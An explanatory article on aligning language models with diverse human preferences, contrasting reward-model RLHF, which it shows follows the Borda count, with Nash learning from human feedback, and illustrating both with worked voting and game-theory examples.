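# Aligning AI with diverse human values as a game between policies rather than the maximisation of one score

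## How models learn from human comparisons, and the ideas from voting and games this needs

AI alignment is the problem of making artificial intelligence systems act in line with human intentions, preferences and norms. For language models, which write text in answer to a prompt, developers usually approach it by showing people pairs of answers and asking which is better. The standard way to use those judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers fit one numerical score to everybody's comparisons and then train the model to write text that scores highly. Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) instead treats the comparisons as the payoffs of a game between models, without fitting a score. The two methods can give different results when people disagree. Understanding why requires knowing how the standard training works, a little voting theory and the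 simplest kind of game.

### The standard pipeline

Learning from comparisons is older than today's language models. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces it to two research groups that in 2011 independently proposed inferring an agent's goal from preferences between behaviours instead of from a hand-written reward. This is practical because most people can recognise a good answer, but few can write a formula for one. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to OpenAI's GPT-3. Labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original 175-billion-parameter model. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is now one part of a longer training process. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from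 Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025, revised November 2026) places it between instruction tuning, which teaches a model the format of question and answer, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

The pipeline starts from a model that can already follow instructions. Such a model is a policy, which is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. Developers sample several responses to the same prompt and ask people to compare them. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine responses at a time. A ranking of nine contains 36 pairwise comparisons.

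Developers then fit a reward model, a function r that takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a single number. Nobody observes this number directly, so they need an assumption that links it to the choices people make. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952:

P(y ≻ y′ | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The sign ≻ means "is preferred to", and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Two responses with equal scores each win half the time. A score gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance of winning, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these probabilities, because they depend only on the gap.

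To fit the scores, developers minimise a loss over the recorded comparisons. Writing y⁺ for the response a person chose and y⁻ for the one they rejected, the loss for one comparison is

L = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

The loss is 0.31 when the chosen response scores 1 point higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 when it scores 1 point lower. Training adjusts the scores to minimise the average loss, which is the same as finding the scores that make the observed choices most probable.

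The Bradley–Terry model gives each option a single score, so it cannot represent a population in which most people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Suppose 73% of people prefer A to B and 73% prefer B to C. The difference in scores is then about 1 for each pair, so it must be about 2 between A and C, and the model has to predict that 88% prefer A to C.

In the last stage, developers train the policy π to earn a high reward without moving far from its starting point, the reference policy π_ref:

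maximise E[r(x, y)] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

E is the average over prompts and the policy's responses to them. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy π has moved from π_ref. It is the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over responses from π, and it is zero when the two policies are identical. The constant τ sets the strength of the KL penalty. Developers need the penalty because the reward model only approximates human judgment, and a policy optimised heavily for the reward model's score can drift into text that scores highly but that people would not like.

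The best policy for this objective gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/τ). Take two responses that the reference policy gives equally often, with a reward gap of 0.2, which corresponds to a 55 to 45 split in people's choices. The trained policy gives the higher-scoring response 55% of the time when τ = 1 and 98% of the time when τ = 0.05. A weak penalty can therefore make the policy give a slightly preferred response almost every time, and it also amplifies any mistake in how the scores combine people's judgments. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) give the same warning in their survey of this field, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*.

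### Is disagreement noise?

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes the usual way to interpret disagreement between raters: each person has a preference, the task captures it, and aggregating their choices recovers the true signal. On this view, raters are interchangeable instruments that measure one quantity with some error, so adding raters improves the measurement.

There is some evidence for this view. Ouyang and colleagues found that their labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. They also split the labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four of the groups at a time. These models predicted the remaining group's choices with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the groups they were trained on. The labellers evidently shared a good deal of judgment. But they had all passed a screening test, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that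 their procedure fits the model to the preferences of a specific group, not to human values in general.

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) separates disagreement caused by noise, such as lapses of attention or unclear instructions, from disagreement that arises because raters must draw on their own beliefs and experience. Better instructions can remove the noise but not a difference in values, and recent studies find plenty of disagreement that does not look like error.

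Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 model responses to mental health prompts, using the same calibrated rubric. Agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.40 is a common minimum for acceptable agreement. It was lowest on suicide and self-harm. Some raters were consistently harsher than others, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. In interviews, the psychiatrists described different clinical philosophies. One put safety first, another prioritised keeping the patient engaged, and the third stressed cultural context. A sample of three is too small to show how common such disagreements are, but it does show that experts can disagree even with training and good instructions.

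A larger study also found that raters disagree. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate responses to gender-related prompts. Men rated the responses 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% higher on emotional awareness than White participants did. Agreement within each group was modest, so demographics explain only part of the variation.

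Both of these studies used ratings. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) used choices, which are closer to what RLHF uses. The study asked 15,000 people in five countries to pick their favourite of four responses to everyday prompts. Three of the four were curated to express different values, for example religious or secular ones, and every country contained substantial numbers of people leaning each way. Ordinary training data may not show this disagreement, because people cannot reveal a preference for a response they are not shown. When the researchers sampled four responses from a model in the usual way, 60 to 80% of the sets contained no response expressing traditional values, or none stressing economic and physical security.

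Some of the disagreement is about things other than deep values. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that annotators diverged on about 39% of the pairs in one dataset of compared responses and 24% in another. Common causes were the length and format of an answer, or a prompt that people could reasonably read in two ways. Still, wanting a shorter answer is a preference, not an error in judging the longer one.

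### The population preference

If disagreement can be real, it helps to have a quantity that records it without explaining it away. The population preference is the share of people who prefer response y to response y′. Suppose the population consists of groups with weights w₁, w₂ and so on, which add up to 1, and suppose P₁, P₂ and so on are the groups' own preferences. Then

P(y ≻ y′) = w₁ · P₁(y ≻ y′) + w₂ · P₂(y ≻ y′) + …

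Suppose 60% of people belong to a group that chooses y nine times out of ten, and the other 40% choose it two times out of ten. The population preference is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), the paper that gave NLHF its name, equivalently describes this as the probability that a person drawn at random prefers y.

The mixture loses information. If everyone leans slightly towards y and chooses it 62% of the time, the result is the same 0.62 as for the two opposed groups. The number also doesn't measure how strongly people care. If some raters have no settled preference, a possibility that *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* examines, their arbitrary clicks are averaged in with everyone else's. These limits apply to any method that uses only the population preference, including NLHF.

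### Three people and a majority cycle

The population preference can also behave in a way that no single person's preferences do. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example with three people and three colours: red (R), blue (B) and green (G). The colours can stand for three possible one-word responses to a prompt.

| | Ana | Bob | Carla |
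|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | R | G | B |
| Second choice | B | R | G |
| Third choice | G | B | R |

Each of the three people has consistent preferences, but when the colours are compared two at a time, the majority preferences form a cycle. Ana and Bob prefer red to blue, Ana and Carla prefer blue to green, and Bob and Carla prefer green to red, so each colour loses to another by two votes to one. This is called a Condorcet cycle, after the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician who studied majority voting.

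No set of scores can reproduce the circle, because red would need a higher score than blue, blue a higher score than green, and green a higher score than red. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) states more generally that transitive preferences may be a fair assumption for individuals but fail for a population. The example shows only that cycles are possible, not how often they occur in real preference data.

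Three terms from voting theory describe contests like this one:

- The **majority margin** of one response over another is the share of people who prefer it minus the share who prefer the other. Red's margin over blue is 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3, and blue's margin over red is −1/3.
- A **Condorcet winner** is a response that a majority prefers to each other response in head-to-head comparison. Ana, Bob and Carla have none, because every colour loses to some other colour.
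- The **Borda score** of a response is the average share of comparisons it wins against the other candidates. Red wins 2/3 of the comparisons with blue and 1/3 of those with green, so its score is 1/2. Blue and green also score 1/2.

The tie breaks if Carla moves red up to second place, making her order blue, red, green. Red now beats both blue and green by two to one, so it is the Condorcet winner. The Borda scores become 2/3 for red, 1/2 for blue and 1/3 for green. Red comes first by both methods here, but the methods can pick different winners, because a Condorcet winner must win every contest, even if narrowly, while a high Borda score can come from winning some contests by a lot. The distinction matters for RLHF because, under ideal conditions, fitting a Bradley–Terry reward ranks responses by their Borda scores.

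Established voting methods can elect different winners from the same rankings. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 voters and three options. Four voters rank the options ABC, four ACB, nine BCA, four CAB and two CBA. C has the highest Borda score. Instant-runoff voting, which eliminates the option with the fewest first places and passes its votes on, removes C and then elects A by 12 votes to 11. The pairwise majorities form a cycle, and the ranked pairs method, which resolves cycles by discarding the narrowest majority, elects B.

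### Games, mixed strategies and equilibrium

NLHF takes its other main idea from game theory. In a two-player zero-sum game, each player picks an action without seeing the other's choice, and whatever one player gains the other loses. Rock-paper-scissors is the familiar case. Counting a win as 1, a loss as −1 and a draw as 0, the payoffs to the player who chooses the row are:

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
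|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 |

Rock-paper-scissors has no best action. A player who always plays rock loses to an opponent who notices and plays paper, and always playing paper or scissors can be beaten in the same way. A player can do better with a mixed strategy, which gives positive probability to more than one action. Playing each action with probability 1/3 gives an expected payoff of zero whatever the opponent does. Against rock, for example, the player draws with rock, wins with paper and loses with scissors, each a third of the time.

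When both players mix in this way, neither can gain by changing strategy alone, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash. An opponent can exploit any other mixture. For example, if one player chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, an opponent who always plays paper wins half the rounds, loses a quarter and earns an average of 1/4 per round.

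The equilibrium probabilities are equal in this game because it is symmetric, but in other games they can differ. If rock's win over scissors counts double, for example, the equilibrium becomes rock 1/4, paper 1/2, scissors 1/4. Paper's probability rises because it beats rock, whose win over scissors now counts for more.

John von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that such a solution exists in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions. Write p and q for the players' mixed strategies and u(p, q) for the first player's expected payoff. Then

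max over p of min over q of u(p, q) = min over q of max over p of u(p, q)

On the left side of the equation, the first player commits to a mixture and the opponent picks the most damaging reply. On the right, the opponent commits first. Without mixing, the order matters a great deal. In rock-paper-scissors, whoever reveals a single action first loses. With mixing, both sides equal zero, and a player can announce the probabilities in advance without doing worse. A strategy that reaches the left-hand maximum is a maximin strategy. It secures the best guarantee against any opponent, which is useful when the opponent is unknown.

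Ana, Bob and Carla's colour preferences have the same structure as rock-paper-scissors. Red beats blue, blue beats green and green beats red, but each win is worth a majority margin of 1/3 instead of 1. NLHF builds its game between policies from this kind of payoff table.

### How voting theory entered alignment research

Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine many people's preferences into a collective decision, took its modern form in the early 1950s with the economist Kenneth Arrow. He proved that, with three or more options, no rule for turning individual rankings into a collective one can meet a short list of reasonable demands unless it makes one person a dictator. The demands include respecting unanimous preferences and ranking any two options only by how people rank those two. Papers connecting the theory to the values of AI systems had appeared by 2017, and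 in 2023 Abhilash Mishra applied Arrow's theorem to RLHF. The position paper by Conitzer and colleagues drew on discussions at a workshop in Berkeley that December, which brought together people from both fields. They argue that a company training a model on many people's feedback is already aggregating preferences, by an opaque rule that it did not choose deliberately. They recommend that developers consider whose feedback they collect, in what form, and how they combine it, using existing results from social choice theory. They do not settle on one voting rule, but they note that a rule may select a probability distribution over responses, which suits language models because they already choose their words at random.

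## Five people and three colours: what a single score does with disagreement

A single score fitted to everyone's comparisons can give the top rank to a response that most people would have voted against. Maura-Rivero and colleagues show this with five people choosing a favourite colour. Two rank the colours red, green, blue, and the other three rank them blue, red, green. Blue is the first choice of three of the five, so it beats each of the other colours in a majority vote, which makes it the Condorcet winner.

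The Borda count puts red first instead. Red wins two comparisons against blue and all five against green, for a total of 7. Blue wins three against each of the others, for a total of 6. Green wins only two, both against blue. Each colour takes part in ten comparisons, so the Borda scores are 0.7 for red, 0.6 for blue and 0.2 for green. Red scores higher than blue because all five people prefer red to green, while only three prefer blue to green.

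### Fitting the scores by hand

A Bradley–Terry fit also puts red first. Suppose developers collect a very large number of comparisons from these five people, with each pair of colours appearing equally often, and write r, b and g for the scores of red, blue and green. The loss is lowest when each colour's predicted wins add up to its actual wins:

σ(r − b) + σ(r − g) = 0.4 + 1 = 1.4

σ(b − r) + σ(b − g) = 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2

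The equation for green follows from these two. The solution is r − b ≈ 0.305 and b − g ≈ 1.241, so red's score is about 1.546 above green's. These gaps give the following predictions:

| Comparison | True share | Share the fitted scores predict |
|---|---|---|
| Red over blue | 40% | 58% |
| Red over green | 100% | 82% |
| Blue over green | 60% | 78% |

Every prediction is wrong by about 18 percentage points, and the fit predicts a majority for red over blue when most people prefer blue. The errors cancel for each colour. For example, red's predicted share is too high against blue by as much as it is too low against green. No choice of scores could get all three comparisons right. Scores that matched the true shares for red against blue and blue against green would have to be equal for red and green, but everyone prefers red to green.

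The second stage of training then enlarges red's small lead over blue. If the reference policy gives the three colours equally often, the trained policy answers red 51% of the time and blue 38% when τ = 1. When τ = 0.1, it answers red 95% of the time.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues confirmed this by training Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. They sampled 2,048 comparisons from the five-person population, fitted a reward model and trained a policy on it without a KL penalty. The policy answered red almost every time. When they removed green from the options and repeated the training, the policy almost always answered blue.

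With only two colours, the fit is exact and blue scores 0.405 above red. When green is added, red scores 0.305 above blue, although nobody ranks green first and nobody has changed their mind about red and blue. This violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, one of the conditions in Arrow's theorem.

### Why the fitted scores follow the Borda ranking

The fit agrees with the Borda count in general. Suppose developers have unlimited comparisons of the possible responses to a prompt, with every pair compared equally often, and the reward model can give each response any score. Then one response gets a higher fitted score than another exactly when its Borda score is higher.

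The proof starts from the loss, added up over all ordered pairs of different responses:

L = −Σ P(y ≻ z) · log σ(r(y) − r(z))

At the minimum, a small change in any one score leaves the loss unchanged, so the derivative with respect to each r(y) is zero:

Σ over z ≠ y of [σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y ≻ z)] = 0

This is the condition used above for the colours, that predicted wins equal actual wins. The actual wins are (m − 1) times the Borda score of y. Now add to both sides a comparison of y with itself, which counts as 1/2. The condition becomes

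f(r(y)) = 1/2 + (m − 1) · Borda(y), where f(t) = Σ over all z of σ(t − r(z))

The function f is the same for every response and increases with t, so the fitted scores rank the responses in the same order as the Borda scores.

The fit has no finite solution if one response wins every comparison, because raising its score always lowers the loss. Developers can prevent this by adding a small penalty on large scores. The penalty adds a constant multiple of t to the function f, but f still rises with t, so the ranking remains the Borda ranking.

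According to Halpern and colleagues, the central equation goes back to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournament results. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952 and Lester Ford in 1957, and Henry Daniels and Thomas Jech later restated it. All of them assumed that the Bradley–Terry model generates the preferences. Lowell Bruce Anderson and co-authors stated the link to Borda in roughly its present form in 2009, and Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, applied it to RLHF. They describe the rater's identity as "hidden context", which affects the choice but is not an input to the reward model. Fitting the reward model averages over this context, and the theorem shows that it does so by Borda's rule.

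RLHF therefore inherits the known weaknesses of the Borda count. For example, Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters can gain by misreporting their preferences. If the three people who favour blue claimed to prefer green to red, the counts would become blue 6, green 5 and red 4, and blue would win.

### Taking the majority vote first

Developers can change the voting rule without changing the reward model. Halpern and colleagues note that many training pipelines collect several judgments of each pair, keep only the majority's choice and discard the rest as noise. The shares P(y ≻ z) used in the fit are then all 0 or 1. By the same theorem, the fitted scores rank responses by how many others they beat in a majority vote, which is the Copeland rule.

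In the colour example, blue wins two contests, red one and green none, so blue comes first whether or not green is among the options. More generally, a Condorcet winner wins all its contests and no other response can, so it always gets the highest score. However, a majority of 51% counts as much as one of 99%. The method also needs several judgments per pair. If only one person judges each pair, the majority vote is that person's choice, and with enough data the fit follows Borda again.

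### Near-duplicate responses

A Borda score is an average over the other candidates, so it depends on which candidates developers include. This is awkward for language models, which often produce many paraphrases of the same answer. The number of paraphrases reflects how the model generates text, so it shouldn't affect which answer developers conclude people prefer.

Voting theorists call a set of options clones if no voter ranks any other option between them. Red and green are clones, since all five people rank green immediately below red. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) gives an example with exact copies. In its population, 40% of people favour a, then b, then c; 30% favour c, then a, then b; and 30% favour b, then c, then a. People choose with some randomness, each following their own Bradley–Terry model.

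The Borda scores are 0.54 for a, 0.50 for b and 0.46 for c, so a comes first. Adding an exact copy of c changes them to 0.51 for a, 0.55 for b and 0.47 for each copy of c, so b now comes first. The copy raises b's score because b beats c 64% of the time, and lowers a's because a beats c only 45% of the time.

Developers can merge exact copies before training, but paraphrases are harder to find. Procaccia and colleagues therefore ask for a stronger property: adding a response very close to an existing one should hardly change any score, and the two should receive nearly the same score. They first place every response as a point in a space where similar texts lie close together. Each response gets a weight equal to the share of the space that lies nearer to it than to any other candidate. They then fit the scores with each comparison multiplied by the weights of its two responses.

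They illustrate the weights with a square whose sides have length 1. Three responses at the corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1) have weights 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the third at (0.9, 1) lowers the first two weights to 0.34 and 0.24. The near-copy and its original share the remaining 0.42, not much more than the 0.375 the original had alone.

Procaccia and colleagues prove that the weighted fit has the stronger property. The proof assumes that each person values nearby responses almost equally and that developers have enough comparisons of every pair, but in practice a generated response may appear in only one comparison. The result also depends on how developers measure distance between texts. Halpern and colleagues observe that developers must therefore decide when two responses count as close, instead of detecting duplicates.

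Procaccia and colleagues also tried the method on a single prompt, "Describe Paris". A language model wrote the descriptions and simulated three types of rater, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. The ordinary fit ranked romance highest by average score, but ranked art highest after the researchers added near-duplicate descriptions. The weighted fit gave each topic roughly the same score before and after the addition. The researchers constructed this case to show the problem and do not claim to know how common it is in real data.

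### Reversing a preference that everyone shares

The Borda theorem assumes that the reward model can give every response its own score. The fit then respects unanimity, meaning that if everyone prefers response A to response B, A gets the higher score. Anyone who prefers B to a third response also prefers A to that response, so A wins at least as often as B against every other response. A also wins the direct comparison with B.

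A real reward model computes all its scores from the same parameters, so it cannot adjust each score independently. Ge, Halpern and colleagues studied the simplest version, a linear reward model, in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024). A linear model represents each response as a fixed list of numbers, and the response's score is a weighted sum of them. They proved that a linear model fitted with the Bradley–Terry loss, or any of a broad family of similar losses, can reverse a unanimous preference.

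Their construction needs only two numbers per response. For example, response A is (2, 1), B is (1, 1) and C is (0, 0). Sixty percent of people prefer a larger sum of the two numbers, so they rank A, B, C. The other 40% prefer a smaller first number, so they rank C, B, A. The best linear fit is 0.27 times the first number, with no weight on the second.

Now take a response C′ that is almost identical to C. Its first number is slightly smaller, and its second number is larger by twice that difference. Everyone prefers C′ to C, the first group because the sum is larger and the second because the first number is smaller. The fitted model gives a higher score for a larger first number, so it scores C′ below C. Adding C′ to the data could change the fit, but Ge and colleagues also add near-copies of A and B, and the fit barely changes if all the copies are close enough to the originals.

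Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, attribute the failure to a limit on the total separation between scores. When people disagree, large gaps between scores increase the loss because some people's choices contradict them. The fit therefore gives most of the available separation to differences between responses that are large or occur in many comparisons, whereas the difference between C and C′ is small and occurs in few.

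A more flexible reward model does not necessarily help. Hollender and Kraiczy proved that the failure can still occur when the score is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or a small neural network of any fixed width (at least two) with suitably limited parameters. The proofs show that bad cases exist, but not how often they arise. Perfect agreement is rare among many raters anyway. Hollender and Kraiczy think the problem matters more when the "voters" are a handful of written principles, as in Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of using such principles to guide the comparisons. A response could then get a higher reward than one that is both more helpful and less toxic.

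A single score can still respect unanimous preferences. Ge and colleagues designed a rule for producing a linear score that never reverses a unanimous preference and follows the majority on every pair whenever a linear score can do so. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents an algorithm that breaks both the unanimity and majority requirements less often than the ordinary linear fit, on synthetic and real data. Hollender and Kraiczy keep the ordinary fit but change the data. They show that, under some further assumptions, the fit respects unanimity if the differences between compared responses are equally long and point equally often in every direction, though it can still go against the majority.

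### The case for a single score

Red may still be the right answer for the five people, because it is nobody's last choice, while two of the five put blue last. Halpern and colleagues describe this as the characteristic strength of the Borda count, which favours broadly acceptable responses over those that a narrow majority likes and others strongly oppose. An assistant that has to give everybody the same answer may do well to choose such a compromise. Critics object that the method favours bland options over distinctive ones.

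We cannot settle the matter from the rankings alone, because they do not show how much each person cares. If the three people who prefer blue would be almost as happy with red, and the other two detest blue, then red gives more satisfaction on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the fitted scores rank responses by average utility when individual deviations from that average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response. The condition fails when one response matters a great deal to a few people and hardly at all to the rest. In their example, a college admissions chatbot learns to leave out a grant for low-income students because most of its users are well off and would rather read about something else.

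A single score is also practical. Ranking 100 responses takes 100 scores, whereas comparing them all in pairs takes 4,950 judgments. A reward model can also score responses that nobody has rated. If the population's choices follow a Bradley–Terry model, the unrestricted fit reproduces every pairwise share exactly. The majority and Borda rankings then agree, and adding copies of a response doesn't change the order of the others. These properties can fail when people's disagreement doesn't fit the model.

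### What a better fit cannot repair

Majority voting on the labels, weighting for near-duplicates and Ge and colleagues' rule all keep one score per response, so the failures they address come from how developers fit the score. Other problems come from using a single score at all.

A single score does not show whether people disagreed about a response. Siththaranjan and colleagues studied this problem with a dataset in which some comparisons judge helpfulness and others judge harmlessness. They tested reward models on 187 pairs of responses to prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. A model trained only on the harmlessness comparisons scored the harmful response higher in 3.7% of pairs, but it was no better than chance at judging helpfulness. A model trained on both kinds of comparison judged helpfulness with 68.2% accuracy, but it scored the harmful response higher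 in 25.1% of pairs.

They then trained a model to predict a range of possible scores for each response and ranked responses by the low end, which penalises those on which the two standards conflict. The harmful response ranked higher in 13.4% of pairs, and accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%. Developers using this method still have to turn each range into one number before ranking, but they can first see the disagreement and decide how much it should count.

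Another problem is that Arrow's theorem applies to scores, because they always put the responses in order. For these five people, taking the majority vote first stops the presence of green from affecting whether red or blue scores higher. But by the theorem, no way of scoring three or more responses can avoid such effects in every population without breaking one of Arrow's other conditions.

A majority cycle like that of Ana, Bob and Carla shows the limits of a single order most clearly. Their three colours tie under Borda, so the ideal fit gives them equal scores, and chance differences in sampling or training can decide which colour scores highest. When Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained Gemma on comparisons from this population, again without a KL penalty, the RLHF policy answered green every time, although two of the three people prefer blue to green.

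## Three groups in a cycle: alignment as a game between two policies

No single score can represent a majority cycle, so NLHF doesn't use scores. Rémi Munos and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, set out the method in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers collect the same comparisons as for RLHF but fit a preference model to them, which takes a prompt and two responses and predicts the share of people who prefer one response to the other. They can start with a language model prompted to pick the better of two responses, then train it on the human comparisons by minimising the average of −log P(y⁺ ≻ y⁻ | x), where y⁺ is the preferred response to prompt x and y⁻ is the other. The predictions for different pairs don't have to fit a single ranking, so the model can predict that most people prefer red to blue, blue to green and green to red.

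A preference model only compares two responses, so it doesn't directly determine which responses a policy should give. Munos and colleagues turn it into a training target by setting up a game between two policies.

### The objective

Both policies answer the same prompt. The payoff to the first policy is the population preference for its answer over the other's, and the second policy gets the rest. Averaged over prompts and responses, this payoff is the first policy's win rate:

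P(π ≻ π′) = E[P(y ≻ y′ | x)], with y drawn from π and y′ drawn from π′

In the example of Ana, Bob and Carla, suppose π answers red half the time and blue the other half. Against a rival that always answers green, red gets one vote in three and blue gets two in three, so π's win rate is 1/2. Against a rival that always answers red, π's win rate is 5/12, because red ties with itself and blue gets one vote in three.

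Developers look for the policy whose worst win rate is as high as possible:

π* = arg max over π of min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′)

For these three people, the solution is to answer each colour a third of the time, which wins half the comparisons against any rival.

Some policy can always guarantee winning at least half the time, and no policy can guarantee more. This is because a rival can copy any policy, and a policy wins exactly half the time against itself. To see that one half is achievable, suppose the rival had to commit first. The player could then copy the rival and win half the time. By the minimax theorem, the order of commitment makes no difference, so the player can also secure one half when it commits first. If both players use π*, a policy with this guarantee, they are in a Nash equilibrium. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes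 this as a different definition of alignment, in which a policy is aligned when no rival beats it rather than when it maximises some hidden utility.

If the policy can choose its answers to each prompt independently, the guarantee holds on every prompt. If it failed on one prompt, another policy could beat π* there, match it on all the others, and so beat it overall. A real language model uses the same parameters for all prompts, so it can only approximate this independence.

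Munos and colleagues also add a KL penalty for each player:

P_τ(π ≻ π′) = P(π ≻ π′) − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + τ · KL(π′ ‖ π_ref)

They prove that this game has exactly one equilibrium, a policy π* that gives each response y to a prompt x a probability proportional to π_ref(y | x) · e^(P(y ≻ π* | x)/τ). This is the formula for the best RLHF policy, with the response's reward replaced by its win rate against π*.

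With the penalty, the guarantee of one half applies to P_τ, not to the win rate. Suppose 60% of people prefer response A to response B, the reference policy gives both equally often, and τ = 0.1. The equilibrium policy gives A 73% of the time, and a policy that always gives A wins 52.7% of comparisons against it. The calculations below leave out the penalty unless stated otherwise.

### Three types of people

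Munos and colleagues illustrate the method with three responses and three types of people. Each type firmly prefers one response to another, and chooses at random when comparing either of them with the third.

| Type | Share of the population | Firm preference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 − ε | y₂ over y₁ |
| 2 | 1/3 + ε/2 | y₁ over y₃ |
| 3 | 1/3 + ε/2 | y₃ over y₂ |

The number ε (epsilon) is small. Type 1 is slightly rarer than the others when ε is positive and slightly more common when it is negative.

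To find the population preference between y₂ and y₁, note that everyone of type 1 chooses y₂, and so do half of the others:

P(y₂ ≻ y₁) = (1/3 − ε) · 1 + (2/3 + ε) · 1/2 = 2/3 − ε/2

The same calculation gives 2/3 + ε/4 for y₁ over y₃ and for y₃ over y₂. All three shares are above one half, so the majorities form a cycle: y₂ beats y₁, y₁ beats y₃, and y₃ beats y₂. The people who choose at random split evenly, so each majority margin equals the size of the type with the firm preference. The margin is 1/3 − ε for y₂ over y₁ and 1/3 + ε/2 for each of the other two pairs.

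Now write p₁, p₂ and p₃ for the equilibrium probabilities of the three responses. The equilibrium policy has an expected margin of at least zero against every response, and of exactly zero against itself. It must therefore have a margin of exactly zero against each response it uses, since otherwise its average against itself would be positive. It also has to use all three. A mixture of two responses loses to a rival that always gives the stronger of the two, and a single response loses to whichever response beats it. This gives three equations:

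Against y₁: p₂ · (1/3 − ε) = p₃ · (1/3 + ε/2)

Against y₂: p₃ · (1/3 + ε/2) = p₁ · (1/3 − ε)

Against y₃: p₁ · (1/3 + ε/2) = p₂ · (1/3 + ε/2)

The last equation makes p₁ and p₂ equal, and the first gives the ratio of p₃ to p₂. Since the probabilities add up to 1,

(p₁, p₂, p₃) = (1/3 + ε/2, 1/3 + ε/2, 1/3 − ε)

### What the reward maximiser does

With ε = 1/30, the types make up 30%, 35% and 35% of the population. The table shows how often each policy in the left column wins against a rival that always gives the response at the top of the column.

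| | Against y₁ | Against y₂ | Against y₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always y₁ | 50% | 35% | 67.5% |
| Always y₂ | 65% | 50% | 32.5% |
| Always y₃ | 32.5% | 67.5% | 50% |
| Equilibrium (35%, 35%, 30%) | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The Borda scores are 0.5125 for y₁, 0.4875 for y₂ and 0.5 for y₃. A Bradley–Terry fit therefore gives y₁ the highest reward, about 0.03 above y₃, and a policy that maximises the reward always answers y₁. If ε changes to −1/30, y₂ has the highest score and the policy switches to always answering y₂. The same change moves the equilibrium only from (35%, 35%, 30%) to about (32%, 32%, 37%).

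The contrast is this sharp only when RLHF has no KL penalty. A strong enough penalty makes RLHF change gradually too. If the reference policy gives the three responses equally often and ε = 1/30, the RLHF policy gives y₁ 34% of the time when τ = 1, 45% when τ = 0.1 and 96% when τ = 0.01.

The bottom row of the table also shows a drawback of the equilibrium, which only ties on average with any rival, however weak. Against a reference policy that gives the three responses equally often, always answering y₁ wins 50.8% of comparisons, while the equilibrium wins 50%. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (Koriyama and Liang, 2026) argues that preparing for the worst opponent makes NLHF more pessimistic than reward-based training, and that this may not be the right objective for fine-tuning. A chatbot's users are not usually trying to find an answer that would beat the chatbot's. However,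 always answering y₁ gives a response that 65% of people would swap for y₂.

### The formula for any three-way cycle

The same method solves every cycle of three responses. If A beats B by a margin a, B beats C by b, and C beats A by c, then

p_A = b / (a + b + c), p_B = c / (a + b + c), p_C = a / (a + b + c)

Each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. In rock-paper-scissors, doubling the margin by which rock beats scissors therefore raises paper's probability.

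The formula also appears in ecology. *Heterogeneous network promotes species coexistence* (Nagatani, Ichinose and Tainaka, 2018) models three species that displace one another like rock, paper and scissors. In a well-mixed population, the species' numbers rise and fall around an equilibrium in which each species' share is proportional to the rate at which one of the other two displaces the other.

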